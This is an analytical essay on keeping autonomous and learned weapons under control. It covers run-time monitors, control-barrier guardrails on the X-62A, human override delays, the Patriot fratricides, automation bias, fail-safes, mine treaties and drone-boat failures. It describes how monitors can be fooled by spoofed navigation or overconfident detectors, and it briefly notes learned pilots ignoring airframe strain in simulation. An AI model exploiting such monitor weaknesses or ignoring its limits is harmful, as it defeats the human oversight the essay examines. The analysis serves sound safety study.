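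Limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that approaches a hill and a forbidden area at the same time, and enters the forbidden area because it climbs away from the hill first. A single system that handles both limits may find a manoeuvre that stays within both, but it takes more time and money to develop. Engineers who use a separate monitor for each limit have to decide in advance which limit the aircraft should break when two conflict.

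### Learned pilots in a real fighter

After the AlphaDogfight contest, DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme moved learned pilots from simulators into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The official account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. The software flew defensively at first, then in nose-to-nose engagements against an F-16 with a human pilot. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

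Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that agents could ignore strain on the airframe in the simulations, and that the team added structural limits before the real flights. Two safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could disconnect the software. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the pilots switched between agents to compare them but never had to take over. Officials would not say how often the software won the dogfights.

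Twenty-one flights without a takeover are encouraging, but the 95 per cent upper bound on the takeover rate is still about 13 per cent of flights. That bound assumes every flight tested the same system, but the team was changing the software throughout. The lack of takeovers also does not show how much the automatic limits contributed, because the safety pilots would have had no need to take over whether the learned pilot never approached a limit or the limits restrained it fifty times.

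*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flight tests of a neural-network controller, explains that the X-62A confines experiments to a smaller range of flight conditions than the aircraft can handle. This gives the safety pilot room to recover if a test exceeds that range. The analysis calls the safety pilot the "last line of safety", and an uncrewed weapon has no such person on board.

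A later trial on the same aircraft tested the limits themselves. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system based on control-barrier functions that they flew in September 2024. Its backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. As the aircraft neared a limit, the system mixed this manoeuvre with the pilot's commands:

action = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

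Far from any limit, *λ* was close to 0 and the pilot flew normally. It rose towards 1 as the margin disappeared.

In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to break through an altitude floor and ceiling, a boundary on the map and limits on g-forces. The system kept the aircraft within the altitude and map limits every time. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the real aircraft's response was more complicated than the simplified model's. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards an altitude limit, and the system started to act well before the aircraft reached the altitude floor. Reducing the pilot's control near the limit could have lessened the bobbing, but the team had chosen to leave the pilot some control.

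A determined human trying to cross a boundary is a good but imperfect substitute for a learned controller that tries to do the same. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested similar limits on a neural-network pilot trained by reinforcement learning, and they kept it in bounds, but only in a simulation of the X-62A. The most useful next evidence would come from a real flight with a learned pilot and a published record of every intervention.

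Developers are producing new learned pilots faster. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a team prepared a new type of network for live flight within six months, whereas earlier training for the DARPA programme could take years. The paper also describes VENOM, a project that plans to turn ordinary F-16s into test aircraft for such software. As developers become able to replace learned pilots more quickly, a monitor that they do not have to verify again for each new pilot becomes more valuable.

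### Uncrewed combat aircraft in 2026

The US Air Force has ordered two uncrewed fighters into production, the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. Both belong to its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, which aims to build drones that fight alongside crewed jets. *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the YFQ-42A was flying with crewed fighters in September 2026, but had not yet begun full teaming trials. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* reports that four of the programme's aircraft are undergoing their largest evaluations so far.

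The YFQ-42A fired its first missile nearly six months after the YFQ-44A did (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile*). The missile flew at a digital target over the Mojave Desert (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). Turkey and Australia have done similar firings with their own drones.

Before the YFQ-42A's shot, the Air Force flew it with inert weapons, partly to check that it carried out operators' commands precisely. This suggests that the aircraft fires when a person orders it to, so the shot is more evidence of how it follows commands than of how a learned system chooses targets.

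War would also test any run-time limits harder than a desert range does. Sofia and colleagues see run-time monitoring as a way for military systems to degrade gradually instead of failing outright, but they warn that methods proven in civilian use still need validation against an enemy.

### What a monitor cannot measure

Position, speed and time suit run-time limits because instruments can measure them and engineers can estimate the largest likely error. These measurements can still deteriorate. If jamming cuts off satellite navigation over a permitted strip one kilometre wide, and the drone's position error then grows by one metre every second, the monitor has to widen its margin on both sides to match. After about six and a half minutes, the two margins meet in the middle and the drone can no longer fly across the strip at 30 metres per second anywhere. The drone can calculate when this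 will happen and leave beforehand. A false satellite signal is worse, because the drone may have no sign that its position is wrong. Engineers can add checks that each reading is plausible, but a gradual deception may pass them.

No instrument measures whether a person is a combatant. The monitor could require the detector to report at least a 0.99 probability that the person is a combatant before an attack, and engineers could prove that the drone never attacks below that score. But the score comes from the same fallible detector that chose the target, so if the detector is overconfident, the monitor will approve wrongful strikes. A soldier who surrenders also becomes protected from attack without necessarily changing position, speed or uniform.

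A separate detector would help if it made different mistakes. Suppose each of two detectors wrongly approves 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. If their errors are independent, both will approve one vehicle in 10,000. If half of the vehicles that fool the first detector also fool the second, both will approve one in 200. Using a different type of sensor and different training data should bring the figure closer to one in 10,000, but the second detector would also be a learned system, with no proof that it identifies vehicles correctly.

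Fixed limits can still reduce the harm from a bad detector by controlling which objects it encounters. If a drone wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles, it will flag about ten on a road that carries 1,000 of them, but probably none in woodland where only 20 pass. A limit on the number of attacks also caps the damage, and the monitor can enforce it by counting them. Run-time assurance is also well suited to enforcing the limits on time and area that Department of Defense policy requires.

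These limits protect only the people the commander chooses to leave outside them. In Zaporizhzhia, a boundary drawn around the Russian drone's assignment would have included the three people who died, so it would not have protected them.

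## What a human supervisor can do in time

A person supervising a weapon might be able to protect people inside the area where it may attack, which a fixed boundary cannot do. The Pentagon's definition requires that the supervisor be able to step in before the damage becomes unacceptable. That depends on how quickly the weapon stops and how much it can destroy in the meantime.

### The five steps of an override

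An override is a human command that stops or changes what a weapon is doing. To issue one, the supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand it well enough to choose a response, and decide to act. The command then has to reach the weapon and take effect.

One person guiding one weapon can recognise a possible mistake and redirect the weapon within seconds. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts an American attack on a suspected radar in Serbia in April 1999. A weapons officer in an F-15E was steering a bomb remotely, using the picture from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer announced a change of aim and steered the bomb into an empty field. The officer had taken about nine seconds to notice the problem, understand it and decide what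 to do, and the command took effect almost at once because the officer was already steering.

Operators of a complicated system can take minutes or hours to understand a fault. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took eight minutes to discover that one valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another was stuck open. A drone's supervisor can order a stop without a full diagnosis, but first has to tell a fault from a correct attack that looks odd.

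The harm grows if several weapons share the fault. If *N* weapons each strike *r* times a second, and the five steps take *T* seconds in total, the number of strikes before the stop is roughly

*N* × *r* × *T*

Suppose 20 drones each strike once every 30 seconds, and a stop takes effect 90 seconds after the fault begins. Each drone strikes three times before it stops, for a total of 60 strikes.

The 90 seconds might consist of 40 to notice the fault, 25 to understand it, 10 to decide, 5 to transmit the command and 10 for it to take effect. Instant transmission would then prevent only about three of the 60 strikes. A display that halved the time needed to notice the fault would prevent about 13.

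All 60 strikes are wrongful only if the fault affects every attack. A fault that affects one attack in ten causes fewer wrongful strikes per minute but is harder to notice. If the supervisor takes ten minutes to notice it and the other steps take as long as before, the drones make about 433 strikes, of which about 43 are wrongful.

The ammunition supply also limits the harm, sometimes before the supervisor can. If each of the 20 drones carries two bombs, the group has used all 40 after a minute, and a stop command that arrives 30 seconds later is too late to prevent any of the bombing.

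### Approving each strike

Scharre, who helped develop the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a weapon could do before anyone corrects it. He compares two imaginary drones that hunt enemy radars with the same sensor and targeting software. One sends an operator a picture of each radar and waits for approval, while the other attacks without approval. If the software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, the first drone can attack only those the operator approves. The second can keep attacking until it runs out of missiles, as can every other autonomous drone with the same software.

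If a confused supervisor does nothing, a supervised autonomous weapon keeps attacking, while a weapon that needs human approval waits. Scharre likens the human to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. US regulators introduced these after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of nearly 10 per cent in the Dow Jones index within minutes.

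In the example with 20 drones, suppose one operator must approve every strike and can handle one request every 30 seconds. Only three strikes can go ahead during the 90 seconds it takes to recognise the fault and stop, instead of 60. But if the army assigns an operator to each drone and they all approve every request, the number is 60 again. Approval therefore limits the harm only if it slows the attacks or if operators sometimes refuse.

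Approval also helps because, as Scharre points out, people make more varied mistakes than identical copies of software do. This protection is weaker if an army has trained all its operators to trust the machine.

Some systems combine automatic safeguards with human approval. The US C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at military bases, automatically marks the airspace around friendly aircraft as closed to fire. An operator then confirms that each target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

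An army that cannot have a human check every strike could let each weapon make only a few strikes before it needs new permission. If 20 drones may each attack once and must then wait for a supervisor to renew permission, a fault they share can cause at most 20 wrongful strikes before the supervisor acts, however long that takes.

### How a stop command can go wrong

A stop command can itself cause harm. Engineers can look for such problems with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how people and machines control one another. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even if none of the components has failed. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and then check every command for ways in which it could be unsafe. Thomas (2013), in *Systems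 Theoretic Process Analysis*, sets out four of these, which apply to a stop command as follows:

| How the command is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The supervisor trusts a high confidence score and lets a faulty drone attack |
| Somebody gives it when it does harm | The supervisor halts a missile defence system while a real missile is approaching |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The supervisor lets the drones attack again before removing a false target from their list |
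| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The drones resume with the fault still present, or circle under a stop order until their batteries run out |

The last row is easy to overlook. Besides pressing the stop button, somebody has to decide when the weapon may start again and what it should do until then. A missile defence system can sit idle on the ground, but a drone in flight has to keep flying, land or crash.

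Analysts then look for reasons why a competent supervisor might give the unsafe command, such as a misleading display or a mistaken belief about the weapon's current mode. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) develop prompts to help analysts find such causes in systems that contain AI. They say their work does not yet fully cover systems with several AI agents or systems that people and AI control together, and a supervised group of drones could be both.

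### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war, even though a crew was supervising each battery. A Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorises it, while one in automatic mode fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how automatic mode came about. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years.

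Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and the computer is more likely to misidentify what it detects. Early studies, in which Hawley took part, suggested that the mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but came to rely on it after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley warned against this reliance in an unpublished 1992 paper.

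The first aircraft lost, in March 2003, was the British Tornado that the computer misclassified as an anti-radiation missile. Waiting would probably have corrected the error, but the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to the Ministry of Defence. Their training focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. Waiting also carried a risk, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been heading for the battery's own radar.

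Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until somebody returned it to "ready". On 2 April, according to Hawley, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, its seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

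STPA is meant to uncover wrongly given commands like this one. The new safeguard had made one order both prepare a launcher and allow it to fire, so a director who wanted a second look could accidentally allow firing without one. Separate commands for the two steps would have removed the ambiguity, as long as the display also showed which mode the battery was in.

US Central Command concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had violated standard launch procedures and two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. This does not quite match Hawley's account, in which the batteries fired at a false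 track and the interceptor then found the jet. This discrepancy matters for prevention because better aircraft recognition would not have removed a false track caused by interference.

Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks this was unfair because the board judged the director in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

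A wider review by the Defense Science Board (2005) found three main weaknesses. The electronic system for identifying friend or foe had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war the Army was fighting. In 30 days, Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties.

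Trusting the system seemed reasonable partly because Patriot batteries shot down only two friendly aircraft, about one for every 20,000 sorties. But there were so few real missiles that those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of the batteries' 11 engagements.

Human supervision failed to prevent either death, but Scharre argues that it prevented more. Crews could halt the system after each mistake, whereas an unsupervised Patriot might have met the same conditions and fired again. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* adds that the crews could physically disable the weapon, which the supervisor of a distant drone cannot do. Because the unsupervised Patriot is hypothetical, nobody can say how many aircraft the crews saved.

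After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. There is often too little time to get permission before engaging a ballistic missile, and Hawley writes that the change effectively removed Patriot from combat. No more Iraqi missiles arrived, so the new rule was never tested against one. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and taught operators how to question the computer's classifications. But as of 2017 it had not made training substantially longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the planned scenario.

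### Whether supervisors question the machine

The Patriot crews showed automation bias, a tendency to rely on automated advice more than its reliability justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment on how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to such advice.

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback and then judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether this adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser had completed extensive training and testing or was still undergoing them, and whether the recommendation was correct.

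Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who got all five practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after more than 25 per cent of the AI's recommendations, compared with 18 per cent for those who got all five right.

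These percentages understate how often people gave way when the adviser disagreed with them. There were only two possible answers, and about half of the recommendations were wrong, so the adviser would have disagreed with participants about half the time. If nobody changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, participants gave way in nearly half of the disagreements. They had little reason to trust their own judgement, though, since they had averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice.

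Changing an answer can also improve it. Among people who had done poorly during practice and later switched between right and wrong answers, about half of those with the least AI background switched from wrong to right, compared with nearly 70 per cent of those with the most. Armies should therefore teach supervisors when to trust a weapon, not just make them more suspicious.

In one respect, the experiment probably makes supervision look easier than it is, because participants gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, whereas a weapon's supervisor usually sees the machine's classification first. The participants were also members of the public looking at pictures for a few minutes, with no lives at stake.

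Real supervisors may have to watch for hours while nothing goes wrong. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley says people are very poor at this kind of monitoring. A long run of correct decisions by the weapon makes them complacent, and they lose the practice and situational awareness they would need to step in. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is fully automated in practice.

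Armies could test their own supervisors more realistically. PsyPost describes a randomised experiment that tested whether working teachers in Greece caught an AI's errors. *Bias in the loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants, varied the quality of an AI's first three suggestions and how much work the task required. An army could use similar methods with trained operators, long quiet shifts and a few faults inserted without warning. It should measure how many seconds operators take to stop the weapon as well as how often they notice the fault, because a correct override after 90 seconds may come after the weapon has already made 60 strikes.

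### Many weapons and a jammed link

Each added weapon leaves a supervisor less time to watch the others. Suppose one person watches the video from 20 drones in turn, for five seconds each. If one drone develops a fault, about 45 seconds will pass on average before the supervisor next looks at its video. A fault that all 20 share will be visible sooner, because it can appear on any screen, but it also does damage 20 times as fast.

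Approving each strike quickly becomes impractical. If each of the 20 drones proposes a strike every 30 seconds, the supervisor receives 40 requests a minute and has 1.5 seconds to check each one. If a proper check takes 15 seconds, the drones need ten supervisors.

If the drones sent alerts only when something looked unusual, the supervisor would have less work, but delays could still grow suddenly. A simple queue model shows this, assuming that alerts arrive at random and take varying times to handle, with an average of 15 seconds. Two alerts a minute keep the supervisor busy half the time, and a new alert waits 15 seconds on average. At 3.6 alerts a minute, the supervisor is busy 90 per cent of the time and the average wait is nine times as long, at 135 seconds. In that time, 20 drones could make 90 strikes before the supervisor looked at the alert.

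A single command that stops the whole group of drones would help once somebody has recognised a shared fault. It would also stop the drones that are working correctly, so supervisors might hesitate to use it. Armies can make the choice easier by deciding in advance what justifies a group stop, such as two confirmed attacks on friendly vehicles within a minute.

Jamming can make even a prompt decision to stop an attack useless. Suppose a supervisor is trying to stop 20 drones, each message has an independent one-in-ten chance of reaching each drone, and the supervisor's equipment repeats the stop command every two seconds. On average, it takes about 20 seconds for a particular drone to receive the command and about 70 seconds for all 20 to receive it. The supervisor also needs a reply from each drone to know that it has stopped. If no message gets through, the supervisor has no control, and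 the harm depends on the weapon's remaining ammunition and flight time, and on what its designers programmed it to do when it loses the link.

A stop command contains far less data than live video, so a supervisor may still be able to stop a drone when jamming prevents them from seeing what it is doing. Scharre suggests keeping supervisors in nearby vehicles, where they could use short-range radio that resists jamming. They could then approve targets from still images, which need much less bandwidth than video. But this would bring people closer to the fighting and reduce one of the main advantages of uncrewed weapons.

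### When the supervisor is wrong

A person can also stop a correct action. Scharre notes that in very fast chess, where a player may have only 30 to 60 seconds, adding a human to a computer does not improve its play and may introduce errors. Hawley warns that operators who trust automation too little could fail to cope with a large missile attack. In 2003, the Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage. If a crew had hesitated before each engagement, it might have avoided shooting down the Tornado but let a missile through.

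Whether overrides do more good than harm depends on how often the weapon is wrong. Suppose a weapon is about to make 1,000 strikes, of which ten would be wrongful. Its supervisor stops eight of those ten but also stops 5 per cent of the correct strikes, or about 50. As before, let *B* be the value of a correct strike and *C* the harm done by a wrongful one. The overrides prevent 8*C* of harm and lose about 50*B* of value, so they are worthwhile only if *C* is more than about six times *B*. This is easily true for the drone hunting trucks near a town, where *C* was 99*B*, but it may be false for a system defending a crowded ship.

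If a fault makes half of the 1,000 strikes wrongful, the same supervisor, with the same error rates, stops 400 wrongful strikes and only 25 correct ones. The overrides are then worthwhile even if the harm of a wrongful strike is only a tenth of the value of a correct one. A supervisor who makes too many errors to review every decision of a weapon that is working properly can therefore still be valuable for stopping one that has developed a fault.

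Overrides are also more likely to be right if the supervisor knows something the machine does not. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had in fact registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little outside information, and the British inquiry thought that more of it would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

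A supervisor can risk a mistaken override when it would do little harm. If a drone is circling above a road, its supervisor can order a 30-second pause, look again and let it continue, and the delay will usually matter little. A pause is much more dangerous when a missile is a minute away, so the crew needs information from outside the system before the alarm sounds.

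## Stopping a weapon that cannot be reached or trusted

Outside information does not help if the supervisor's command never reaches the weapon. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia had no antenna, so nobody could have ordered it to stop, and jamming can cut off other weapons just as completely. In other cases the command arrives but faulty software does not act on it. Defense One notes that a software "kill switch" needs both a working link and a system that still responds to software commands.

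Engineers can therefore build some responses into the weapon. A fail-safe puts a weapon into a less dangerous state when something fails. It needs a trigger that the weapon can detect by itself, such as two minutes without a message from its operator, and an action that follows automatically.

### Six fail-safe actions

| Action | Possible trigger | What it needs to work | Whom it may endanger |
|---|---|---|---|
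| Hold fire | Lost link, disagreement between sensors | A dependable way to block firing, separate from the software that chooses targets | Troops or ships that the weapon was defending |
| Loiter | Short loss of link | Fuel or battery power, a good position estimate, clear airspace | Other aircraft, and people below if the power runs out |
| Return | Long loss of link, low battery, end of the permitted time | Navigation, enough power for the trip, friendly forces who recognise the weapon | People along the route and at the base, because the weapon may come back armed |
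| Land or drift | Engine fault, too little power to return | Clear ground or open water | People who find the weapon, and vessels in its way |
| Self-destruct | Timer, missed target, exit from the permitted area | A working trigger and explosive charge | Anyone near the weapon when it explodes |
| Self-deactivate | An essential part, such as a battery, runs out | A weapon that cannot function without that part | Anyone nearby until the part runs out, and clearance teams afterwards |

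Designers can combine these actions. A drone that loses its link might hold fire immediately, circle for a few minutes in case the link returns, and then fly home. Its battery limits how long it can circle. Suppose the drone has power for 60 minutes and loses contact after flying straight out for 25. It needs 25 minutes to get back, so it can circle for at most ten. If a headwind cuts its ground speed by a third, the return takes 37.5 minutes, and the drone cannot get home even if it turns round at once. It then has to land somewhere else or destroy itself, and someone must have chosen which before the flight.

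Self-deactivation differs from the other five methods because it relies on a component running down. A broken timer or a bad detonator can prevent self-destruction, but a battery will eventually go flat. The weapon stays dangerous until then, and even afterwards it still contains explosive. A clearance team can't tell by looking whether it is live.

### Stopping completely or carrying on

None of the six actions is safe everywhere. A drone that destroys itself over empty woodland harms nobody, but over a crowded market it might kill more people than its planned attack would have. Holding fire protects bystanders from a drone that targets trucks, but if the weapon is a ship's defence against a missile, holding fire exposes the crew. Before launch, a commander could load different actions for different areas, such as self-destructing over woodland and flying to the nearest field when over a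 town. The correct action would then depend on the drone's position, which jamming may have made uncertain.

Some weapons are designed to stop when any important part fails. Others keep working in a reduced form, which engineers call graceful degradation. Stopping is easier to test because every fault leads to the same state. A drone that carries on needs rules for each combination of working and failed parts. Four parts, such as a radio link, satellite navigation, a camera and a heat sensor, have 16 combinations, and ten have 1,024.

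Sofia and colleagues, who favour graceful degradation, also list "dynamic risk-acceptance adjustment" among the things that run-time monitoring makes possible. This would be dangerous in an attack drone if the adjustment could increase the risk it accepts as well as reduce it. A drone that lost its heat sensor and then accepted a lower probability that its target was valid would be taking more risk just as its evidence got worse. Automatic adjustments should only be able to make such a drone more cautious.

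One weapon can also combine the two designs. A drone with a damaged camera could keep flying with reduced functions while a separate switch blocked its warhead. A ship's defence system that had lost a sensor might still engage fast objects flying straight at the ship, because holding fire could be the worst choice.

### The rules of 1907

Governments wrote fail-safe requirements into a treaty more than a century ago. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the U.S. State Department, banned the use of some weapons unless they met these conditions:

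- An unanchored contact mine had to become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it ceased to control it.
- An anchored contact mine had to become harmless as soon as it broke loose from its moorings.
- A torpedo had to become harmless once it had missed its target.

The triggers were a clock, a physical event and a failed attack. A drone could use similar triggers, such as the time since its last message, leaving its permitted area or missing a target. It could detect the first two without recognising anything it sees.

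Other parts of the treaty were much weaker. For anchored mines that stayed in place, states promised only to "do their utmost" to make them harmless within a limited time. States whose mines did not meet the standard had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. The treaty also applied only in wars where every country fighting had joined it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the treaty's history, finds that the treaty has not strictly applied in any war since, though it has influenced customary law on sea mines.

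### One mine in a thousand

*Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* set numerical limits for mines on land. It took effect in December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to its United Nations status page.

The limits cover anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance by aircraft, artillery or similar means. No more than 10 per cent may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same limits unless they are in a marked area that troops monitor and keep civilians out of.

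The two safeguards combine as follows:

P(mine still works) = P(self-destruction fails) × P(back-up fails, given that self-destruction failed)

If self-destruction fails 10 per cent of the time and the back-up independently fails 1 per cent of the time, the result is

0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one in 1,000. The protocol does not state the 1 per cent. It is the failure rate that the back-up needs if self-destruction fails as often as the protocol allows. Out of 10,000 mines, 1,000 would remain after 30 days and ten would still work after 120.

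This calculation is correct only if the failures are independent. In the same 10,000 mines, the back-up fails in 100. Suppose half of those failures come from a manufacturing fault that also prevents self-destruction. Those 50 mines will all remain live, along with about five in which both safeguards fail by chance, for a total of about 55. If the cause of every back-up failure also prevented self-destruction, 100 mines would remain live, or one in 100, even though each safeguard's failure rate would be the same as before.

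Cold weather could interfere with both a mine's self-destruction and its deactivation when the battery runs down. A very cold battery may deliver too little power to set off the self-destruct charge, and may also lose its remaining charge more slowly, so the mine could become dangerous again in spring. Relying on one battery can also make a mine safer. If the battery is dead from the start, self-destruction fails, but a mine that needs battery power to explode is harmless anyway. Designers should therefore try to arrange shared parts so that their most likely failure disarms the weapon.

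Assuming independence also makes far fewer tests seem necessary. By the 3/*n* rule, about 3,000 mines must be tested without a failure to show directly that fewer than one in 1,000 will remain live. Testing the mechanisms separately takes about 30 mines for self-destruction and 300 for the back-up, but those 330 tests don't show whether the two mechanisms tend to fail in the same mine.

A back-up must also disable every dangerous part of the weapon. Some mines have an anti-handling device, which activates when somebody tampers with the mine. The protocol bans self-deactivating mines whose anti-handling device can still work after the mine has deactivated, since the device could kill someone who assumed the mine was safe because its battery was flat.

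The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines and sets no comparable limit on how often a fail-safe may fail. Drones could create a similar problem. If an army launches 10,000 attack drones, 2,000 find no target, and self-destruction fails in 10 per cent of those, 200 live warheads will be left on the ground.

### A torpedo that turns back

The 1907 rule on torpedoes deals with a weapon that has already missed. A torpedo can also circle back and hit the vessel that fired it if its steering jams soon after launch. Submariners call this a circular run.

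Suppose a torpedo travels at 20 metres per second and its rudder jams in a turn with a radius of 200 metres. It will complete the circle, about 1,257 metres, in 63 seconds. A submarine that has barely moved in that time may be in the torpedo's path. The crew may not notice soon enough, and may have no way to send the torpedo a command.

An onboard device could compare the torpedo's heading with its launch course, then stop the motor and disarm the warhead once the torpedo had turned through 180 degrees. In this example that would happen after about 31 seconds, when the torpedo was 400 metres from its starting point. The device needs no radio link and does not have to identify anything. But if the torpedo is turning because its gyroscope gives a false heading, a device that reads the same gyroscope won't detect the turn. Giving the device its own gyroscope would remove this shared cause of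 failure.

A 180-degree limit would also prevent a homing torpedo that misses from turning round for another attack. Designers could instead allow the turn and disarm the warhead only near the launching submarine. That would require measuring the submarine's position, which is harder than measuring a heading.

### The anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatla, a South African army training centre. An early report in the Mail & Guardian, based on a story in the Saturday Star, described a "computerised" gun that swung wildly and emptied its magazine while an officer tried to stop it.

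The defence minister gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota, 2007). He said eight twin-barrelled 35 mm guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, to fire at targets on the ground. They were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the gun and clamps the barrel in position. The guns' computerised limits on where they could point applied only in electric mode. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing. When its crew resumed firing, the gun swung left along the line and one barrel fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second. Fifteen more soldiers were injured.

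*Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (Mail & Guardian, 2007) reports that the burst lasted an eighth of a second, while *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds. Either way, an override would have come too late. The weapons officer who steered a bomb away from a Serbian church in 1999 needed about nine seconds, despite already being at the controls.

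*Lekota* (Semono, 2008) reports that a board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The connection between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa. If the army had picked eight of the 48 guns at random, the chance that at least one had a sheared pin would have been about 87 per cent. Yet two days before the accident, another battery had completed the same exercise, firing 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without trouble.

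According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police both cleared the software and found no human negligence. Richard Young, the head of a defence technology company, disagreed about negligence, saying the available information suggested that the gun's end-stops were not in place. The end-stops would have prevented the gun from swinging outside a set arc and disconnected its electrical and hydraulic systems.

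The gun was not operating autonomously, so the accident is poor evidence about machines that choose targets. It is better evidence for using physical limits rather than software ones, because a properly fitted steel stop works in every mode, including those that bypass the software. The board recommended a redesign and new operational tests before the army accepted the guns again.

### Drone boats adrift

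The US Navy's trials in 2025 had the opposite problem: stopping created the danger. In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats that used Lattice, control software made by Anduril. According to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025), in an extract reproduced in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled. The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reports that more than a dozen idled.

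Idling left the boats drifting, a potential hazard to other vessels, though it is a reasonable fail-safe for one boat on an empty sea. Personnel worked through the night to tow the boats ashore, finishing at 9 a.m. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. Anduril replied to the press coverage that the reported failures were a "tiny fraction" of thousands of tests. Even if that is true, the proportion of failed tests doesn't measure how serious it is when a single fault stops a dozen boats at once.

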